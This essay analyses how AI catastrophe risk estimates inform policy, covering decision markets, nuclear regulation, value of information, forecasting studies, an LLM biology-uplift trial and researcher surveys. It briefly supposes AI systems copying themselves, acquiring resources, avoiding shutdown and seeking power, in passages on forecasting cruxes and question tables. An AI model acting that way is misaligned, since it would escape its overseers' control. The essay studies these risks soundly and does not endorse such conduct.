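The law lowers the risk in both worlds. Averaged over the two, the risk is 11% if somebody makes the law pass and 17% if somebody blocks it, so delta is 6 percentage points. An observer who only learns that the strict law passed would estimate the risk at 18%, because eight in nine of the cases in which it passes occur in the dangerous world. If the observer learns that it failed, the world is probably calm and the estimate is about 8.7%. Subtracting the second estimate from the first would lead someone to conclude wrongly that the law adds more than 9 percentage points of risk.

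The earlier example of a testing rule avoided this problem by assuming that the vote had nothing to do with how dangerous the technology was, which will rarely be true of real votes. Experts asked for the chance of catastrophe "if strict regulation passes" will give answers that mix the law's effects with what its passage suggests about how dangerous AI is. A better survey would ask them to hold today's evidence about AI fixed and estimate how the risk would differ if a narrow vote went one way or the other.

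### The dispute over decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to compare decisions. Governing this way later became known as "futarchy". In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight gives the example of Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla, deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. One market takes bets on Tesla's share price in six months and refunds them unless Musk is fired. A second takes the same bets but refunds them unless he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, perhaps Denholm should fire him. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* apply the same method to war, comparing the probability of war if the United States moves troops with the probability if it doesn't. A parliament could in principle use a pair of markets to estimate delta for an AI law.

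Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, objects that such prices reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. Traders might think Musk is a mediocre chief executive whose departure would help Tesla a little. They might also have heard a rumour that Denholm has come to hate him and wants to destroy his fortune. If she fired him, the rumour would become more credible, and she might then wreck Tesla to hurt him. Traders would therefore bet on a lower price if he goes. A market on nuclear war has the same problem. If Donald Trump declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of a clash with Russia, but they would also infer that he was in a combative mood and might do other dangerous things.

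Anders_H made the same point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which describes an imaginary society that makes a wrong decision by following such markets. Dynomight first made it in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, which compares the markets to medical studies that only observe patients. People with high vitamin D levels die at a little over half the rate of people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer, and they smoke less.

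Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that the problem remains even if the organiser promises to obey the market so that nobody's mood or private knowledge affects the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, but nobody yet knows which, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. After a week of trading, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts cost more, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay a dollar. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. The contract is therefore worth buying at almost any price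 below a dollar.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this. When the organiser cancels bets below a certain price, traders neither gain nor lose from their beliefs about what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Two people who agree about the cases where bets stand but disagree about the rest will therefore pay the same for a contract under any payout formula.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased and says that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. But he attributes the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. He has warned about this "decision selection bias" since 1999. Bolton Bailey ran a version of the coin game with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. The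 traders overpriced coin B before the reveal, but by the close the prices correctly reflected each coin's chances.

Dynomight then proposed a game in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser settles the bets at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. Before any news, a fair price for coin B is about 74 cents, although its true chance of heads is 59%. Flipping B instead of A loses only one percentage point here, but the loss can be larger. Under the same rules, a trick coin with a 45% chance of being all heads would have a fair price of about 62 cents, so it would be chosen over the 60% coin if the organiser settled early.

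Hanson's remedy is to make the price reflect what the decision-maker knows at the time of the decision. He would let people with inside information trade and have the decision-maker announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. If nobody knows when the right time to act will be, he would open a new market just before each possible time, with "wait" as one of the options. For the strict AI law, this would mean trading on the eve of the vote, when traders know everything that legislators know about which world they are in. In the dangerous world, traders would then price the risk at 20% with the law and 30% without it, which is the right comparison. The remedy works less well when the relevant fact is one leader's private intention, because the person who knows it may not want to trade.

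A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias mainly affects options that are unlikely to win. Suppose the options are cancer treatments, and one is cutting off the patient's left leg, which is right only if rare test results come back. Traders can safely bid up that contract while it has little chance of being chosen, but will sell if it seems about to win for no good reason. The market might then still pick the best option even though the other prices were wrong. But a minister deciding whether a law is worth its cost needs to know the size of delta, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

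Randomising some decisions avoids the problem more directly. The decision-maker promises to let a lottery decide in, say, 1% of cases, and bets stand only in those cases. A choice made by lottery reveals nothing about the world, so the two prices differ only by the effect traders expect the choice to have. Hanson and Dynomight both accept this, and Dynomight stresses that every such fix has drawbacks. The lottery may require the decision-maker to do something that looks wrong, and traders have to tie up money in bets that will nearly always be refunded.

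A parliament is unlikely to pass or reject a major AI law by lottery, and nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. A regulator could more easily randomise smaller decisions, such as which companies get an unannounced inspection this year, and then compare the number of serious incidents at inspected and uninspected companies. This would show how inspections affect incidents, but estimating their effect on catastrophes would still require an argument about how incidents and catastrophes are related.

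### Pascal's mugging

For one person deciding whether to work on AI safety, delta (the difference their action makes) may be extremely small. Critics sometimes call such work a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A common reply is that AI safety can't be a mugging because p(doom) is high. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) thinks both the critics and this reply are wrong.

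In Thornley's version of the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at "1 in a bajillion", but he replies that this can't be a mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. His argument fails because 50% is the risk without his help, and your decision depends on the chance that giving him your wallet changes how the coin lands.

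One commenter defended the common reply as an argument about what governments should do. When people say that p(doom) is high, they usually assume that society could lower it a great deal. Another participant accepted this assumption for governments but thought it was far too doubtful for individuals to leave unstated. That seems right about individuals but may concede too much about governments. Even if a government could lower the risk by some means, it doesn't follow that a particular bill would, as the two members of parliament showed.

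Another reply is that tiny contributions can add up. In a vast crowd in the alley, each person might be able to buy a tiny share of the change that would send everyone to heaven. If they all refused because their own shares were negligible, they would all keep their money and go to hell. People who cooperate should therefore judge their actions as a set. This reply works only if the whole set does change the outcome, so the question becomes how large everyone's combined delta is.

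Small probabilities are also less exotic than the mugging story suggests. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, by Gregory Lewis, points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. If 10,000 people working on AI safety together reduced extinction risk by one percentage point, the average share would also be one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 8,000 lives per person in expectation. An extra worker might add much less than the average, and could do harm, since people in the field disagree about which projects make things worse.

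Thornley thinks a reader's chance of averting doom is high enough to act on, because almost any reader is within about four acquaintances of the presidents and company heads who matter. This is weak evidence when so many other people are just as close. If a hundred million of them shared equally in removing the whole risk, each would lower the probability of doom by less than one in a hundred million. Somebody with relevant skills or a seat on a committee could do far better than that, but they would have to show it from their own circumstances, not from a high p(doom).

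### How American regulators came to judge reactors by changes in risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked for half a century with estimates of both the total risk and the difference an action makes, starting with the total. By the early 1970s its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to the agency historian's account in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). No American commercial reactor had melted down, so engineers had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of the individual failures that could lead to one.

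Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which took three years and about 60 people. His team drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which traced its failure back to faulty pumps and valves or operator mistakes. For example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed once in 100 attempts, a meltdown by that route would happen about once in 100,000 years. The team added up the frequencies of thousands of these routes.

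The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. Most core melts would kill nobody. The summary put the average American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year. It also calculated that the 100 reactors were as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. The charts for such comparisons allowed for the reactor probabilities being off by a factor of five either way.

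Critics attacked the numbers so forcefully that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not say whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The original team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate, but had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which lowered it. The reviewers were certain only that the margins of error were much too narrow. Defenders of the study agreed on this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the error margins were too small by a factor of 13 and that the central figure was probably 12 times too high.

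The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had found that small leaks of coolant and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the agency paid too little attention to these in its research and rules. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. The agency's chairman sent this statement to Congress with instructions that still allowed staff to use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs or requirements, if they took the criticisms into account (Hendrie, 1979). Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that operators mishandled.

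A comparison can be reliable even when the totals from the same model are not, because many errors cancel. Suppose a model puts core damage at 50 per million reactor-years, and a backup pump would cut this to 40. If the model has left out earthquakes, which add 100 with or without the pump, the true figures are 150 and 140. The baseline was too low by a factor of three, but the reduction of 10 was exactly right. If the model has instead understated every route to an accident by half, the true figures are 100 and 80. The absolute reduction is then wrong by a factor of two, but the relative reduction is still 20%. Both the absolute and relative reductions are wrong if the error concerns the pump itself. If the pump shares a power supply with the one it is meant to back up, and the model treats them as independent, the true benefit could be almost nothing.

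Since July 1998 the agency has had a guide for owners who want to change a plant in ways that may affect its risk, such as testing a piece of equipment less often. The latest revision is from January 2018, according to NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list updated in February 2026. Under that revision, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the agency judges a request by the change in core damage frequency (the expected number of damaged cores per reactor per year) together with the plant's total.

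| Calculated change per reactor-year | What staff need to know about the plant's total |
|---|---|
| Any decrease | Nothing |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | No calculation needed, but if the total seems well above 1 in 10,000, the owner should look for ways to lower it |
| Increase from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | It must be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Staff would not normally consider the request |

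The NRC would consider a change that adds 4 per million to a plant's yearly risk of core damage if the plant's total were 50 per million, the figure that Rasmussen's team calculated. It would normally refuse to consider the same change at a plant with a total of 200 per million. A parallel set of limits for large, early releases of radioactivity is ten times stricter.

The cost-loss rule treats the two plants the same, because an extra 4 per million does the same expected harm at both. The NRC treats them differently because of uncertainty. It wants reactors to run with a margin above the minimum level of protection, since new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry, and a plant with a high total has already used up its margin. The baseline also helps the NRC catch owners who make many small changes, since ten increases of just under 1 in a million would add up to nearly 1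 in 100,000. Because of the same uncertainty, the NRC never decides on the calculation alone. Owners also have to keep several independent layers of protection and monitor the results, and the guide describes the boundaries in the table as deliberately blurry.

In 2026 the NRC proposed letting owners use calculated risks to show that a change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. Critics had long argued that the calculations were not good enough for their existing uses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident, and later that it was only twice as likely. An error of that kind could put a plant on the wrong side of the limit on its total risk. The group's other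 example, a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric, is more damaging to a rule about changes. The system was highly reliable on paper but much less reliable in practice, and that kind of error would directly affect the calculated difference in risk for any change involving the system.

The NRC could discover that error because reactors had been running for years and somebody had recorded when the equipment failed. An AI regulator who adopted the same approach could manage without an agreed p(doom), at least for changes that clearly lower the risk, but would need similar records of how often each safeguard fails.

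## What better information about a risk is worth

Records of how often safeguards fail take years to build up, and a good estimate of the risk itself can also be expensive. A decision-maker can work out in advance what such information would be worth, which is how much better they can expect to do by getting it before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 article under the name "information value theory".

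### Perfect and partial information

The expected value of perfect information is the average loss from the best choice made without knowing the truth, minus the average loss if the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing.

Suppose the minister's only option is a testing rule that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe costing 100, and the minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, above the minister's 2% threshold for acting, so without more information the minister should adopt the rule.

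If a study could reveal which figure was right, the minister would still adopt the rule at 9%. At 1%, the rule would cost 1 unit and save only half a unit, so the minister would drop it and be half a unit better off. The 1% figure has a 50% chance of being right, so the study is worth 0.25 units.

Now suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. The average is still 5%, but both figures are above the threshold. The minister will adopt the rule whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

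Real studies give only a partial signal, which may be wrong. The value of a study comes from the same subtraction, except that the decision-maker chooses after seeing the signal rather than the truth. Suppose a study can tell a risk of 1% from one of 9%, but is right only 80% of the time. A reassuring result would lower the minister's estimate from 5% to 2.6%, which is still above the threshold. The minister would keep the rule whatever the study found, so this study is worthless too. If it were right 95% of the time, a reassuring result would lower the estimate to 1.4%, and the minister would then save 0.3 units on average by dropping the rule. Half of all results would be reassuring, so the study would be worth 0.15 units. For this decision, a study has to be right more than 87.5% of the time to be worth anything.

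Information can therefore change beliefs a great deal and still be worthless for a decision. The minister might do better to study how well the rule works instead of how large the risk is. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 5%, but the rule is equally likely to remove all of it or none. Finding out which is true would be worth 0.5 units, twice as much as learning whether the risk is 1% or 9%, because half the time the minister would avoid the full cost of a useless rule.

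### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on long-term risks, uses "value of information" in another sense, to mean how much people would learn about a risk from finding out whether an event happens. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's search for the near-term events that would teach people the most about the risk of extinction from AI.

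They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and 3 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions in tournaments. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewers then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot. The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

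After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and eleven experts made more careful forecasts on a shortlist. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. For each question, they estimated the chance of the event, P(c), and the chance of extinction if the event happened, P(U|c). The chance of extinction if it didn't happen follows from these and the person's overall estimate, P(U). The researchers then calculated

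VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when the answer leaves the estimate unchanged, and it grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. An alarming but very unlikely event gets a low score because the formula weights each change by its probability. The researchers divided each score by the highest one possible for that person, so that scores could be compared across people with different starting estimates. A question would reach that maximum only if its answer settled whether extinction would happen.

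| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high and signs for safety are poor by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
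| No highly capable, aligned AI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the test in a well-known bet about imitating humans before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year on its own by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| A popular question about language models and chess | 0.00% | not asked |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites. The order within the table is much less reliable. Most of the 3.55% in the second row comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

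The formula measures how far an answer would move someone's belief, not how much it would improve a choice, because it doesn't include actions, costs or losses. The two measures can even rank questions in opposite orders. In the next table, the minister considers four possible studies. Each would reveal which of two equally likely risks is the true one. The risks are invented, and the scores come from the institute's formula.

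| What the study would distinguish | Institute's score | Value to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| 3% from 60% | 35% | 0 |
| 1% from 9% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 1% from 4% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 3% from 7% | 2% | 0 |

The study with the highest score has no value for the minister's decision, because the minister would adopt the rule whether the probability was 3% or 60%. Its score is more than twice the best average in the institute's survey.

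The interviewers also didn't ask whether an event would cause extinction or only be correlated with it. Superforecasters thought extinction would be slightly less likely if no aligned AI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were imagining a world with no very capable AI of any kind. That is a sensible forecast, but a minister who read it as advice might stop funding alignment research.

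### What could bring sceptics and worried experts together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also published in 2024, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of a larger question. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about AI and hardly persuaded each other. For the new study, the researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, 9 of them superforecasters, to work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

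The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited political and public attention to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well.

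The best shared crux was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The worried group's median probability for this was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much this could help by comparing a sceptic at 0.2% with a worried participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the worried participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If METR didn't find them by 2030, which both thought more likely, the worried participant would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Overall, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about 5%, or 1.2 points. (Their measure uses logarithms;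 a simple average of the two outcomes gives about 1 point.) Most of the expected agreement would come from the worried participant becoming less worried.

Some answers would probably widen the gap between the groups. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said by 2030 that their estimates had halved, the median worried participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change. But the worried group gave this only a 20% chance. If it didn't happen, they would become more worried, and the sceptics again wouldn't change. For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

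It isn't surprising that no single question could narrow the disagreement much. As the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its summary of the project, people who expected one answer to settle a large disagreement would already disagree less. Several answers together might narrow it more, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts that combined them.

One question that matters directly to the minister scored zero. The median member of each group would not change their estimate on learning that the US government had, by 2030, required AI systems to be tested before deployment. The worried group's median was 21% with or without the requirement. They may have considered testing useless, or they may have taken the requirement partly as a sign of danger, like the strict AI law in the earlier example. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants read events as signs in this way,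 and they warn against treating the answers as estimates of a policy's effect. The minister can therefore learn almost nothing from this zero about whether to adopt the rule.

Settling the best crux would probably leave about 95% of the gap. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery.

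Settling the dispute would be worth a good deal to the minister with three policies to choose from. The groups' median probabilities for a disaster that kills 60% of humanity were 1% and 32%, and the minister should do nothing at 1% and introduce licensing at 32%. A sceptic in the study doubted that the gap mattered for policy, writing that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of such a disaster as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. If that is right, even a perfect crux would have no value to a government. It may be right for cheap measures that work well.

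### The Active Site trial

Forecasters rarely get to see how a well-designed experiment changes estimates of a catastrophe's probability. They had one opportunity when Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology, ran a trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial.

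The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without protocols or guidance from other people. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research.

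Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Other measures suggested that LLMs helped modestly. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, although no improvement was also plausible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

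The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of them had overestimated both the novices and the models.

| Forecasters | Median forecast without LLMs | Median forecast with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
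| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

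The trial's result may not explain the whole change. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and the institute had no comparison group that repeated the survey without learning the results. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They had less reason to be surprised, which suggests that something besides the result affected them, though 15 people are too few to be sure.

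A fall in the estimated risk from 0.3% to 0.2% would probably change few real decisions. Suppose a government is considering a biosecurity programme that would halve the risk for a year, and that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The programme is worth $1.5 billion at the earlier estimate and $1 billion at the later one. The new estimate changes the choice only if the programme costs between $1 billion and $1.5 billion.

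An AI company deciding whether to block dangerous biology questions would learn even less from the fall. The estimate includes outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI, such as ordinary laboratory accidents, so the company can't tell how much of the 0.2% its safeguards would remove. In a separate 2025 survey, the institute asked about particular safeguards. The trial's result is more relevant than the fall, but a cautious company would probably keep its safeguards anyway, because the trial doesn't rule out a large effect and today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

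The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question would be more useful to the company. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without. Their median estimate for an outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, safeguards that prevented the whole increase would be worth about $4 billion a year, before subtracting their own cost.

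This gives a rough way to value another trial. If there is a 2% chance of such a result, and it would persuade a company to add safeguards it would otherwise leave out, the trial would be worth up to $80 million for a single year's protection, which is probably far more than it costs to run. The trial would have no value for that decision if the company would add the safeguards whatever the result, or would refuse to add them even after an alarming one. The forecasters expected only about 7% of people with LLMs to succeed in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030.

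### When nobody knows the options yet

One objection to these calculations is that they require a list of actions, which decision-makers often don't have. Nobody choosing forecasting questions today knows which AI bills a parliament will debate in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues argue that questions whose answers would change beliefs a lot are likely to be more useful for future decisions, even if those decisions aren't yet known. An answer that doesn't change anyone's estimate of the risk can't affect a later decision through that estimate, whatever the options are.

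This argument has some mathematical support. Suppose many decision-makers face the same loss and can each buy complete protection, but at different prices, so their thresholds differ. Suppose also that as many thresholds fall between odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 as between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, and so on across the scale. The total value of a piece of information to all these decision-makers is then proportional to the institute's score. So if you have no idea who will use a forecast or what protection will cost, belief movement is a reasonable proxy for the value of information.

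It is a poor proxy for someone who knows even one of the options. The minister has a testing rule with a threshold of 2%, and can ignore any question whose answer won't move the estimate across it. The institute's research plan includes a later stage in which experts estimate which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost. The institute could bring part of that stage forward at little expense by giving interviewees a short list of possible policies and asking which events would change their recommendation.

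The score also doesn't account for when an answer arrives. The superforecasters' most informative event was an AI disaster that kills over a million people and leads to no effective response. Learning that this had happened would change many people's estimates, but a government would want to choose its safeguards long before then.

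## How far AI extinction estimates can be trusted

*Conditional Trees* took its estimates of extinction risk from only 19 people. Most of the group estimates quoted in policy debates come from two larger exercises, a forecasting tournament in 2022 and a survey of AI researchers in 2023. Both exercises predate nearly all of today's AI systems, but they still matter because their organisers published enough detail for others to see where the numbers came from.

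### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those it could reach. For the best-known question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

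The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk reanalysed the answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report that researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), but neither figure would show readers how much the researchers disagreed.

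AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean only to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. The researchers surveyed may have expected nearly all of the danger to fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

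Wording had a much larger effect on questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. If describing almost the same event in two ways can shift the forecast by 69 years, respondents probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

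Some critics suspected that researchers alarmed about AI were more likely to reply to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports complaints about how the questions were framed and about AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds well to the concern about who replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the last page. People who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

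That last result clears the activists, but people who have barely considered the question give the same figure as everyone else, so 5% may simply be what people say when they can't rule something out. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, to guess the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower.

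Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the question. People who attend such an event are probably worried already, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. AI researchers are a less obviously slanted group, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them know little about basic AI safety concepts. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon.

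### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate make forecasts and try to change one another's minds from June to October 2022. Because nobody could check a forecast about 2100, the institute paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what the other participants would say.

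| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The gap on AI would matter to a minister whose threshold for acting was 2%, because that threshold lies between the two groups' medians. People within each group also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

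Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. They had worked in teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, reading hasty notes and often waiting over a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But a better format would probably not have produced agreement, since the smaller groups that later spent eight weeks on AI alone hardly converged either.

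Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so a person's estimate of AI risk may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions. Four were about how well AI would do on tests and in competitions, and both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

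| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

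The accuracy scores are only weak evidence that the experts' 3% estimate deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were less accurate on the price of clean hydrogen. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also compares each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risk and finds almost no relation between them.

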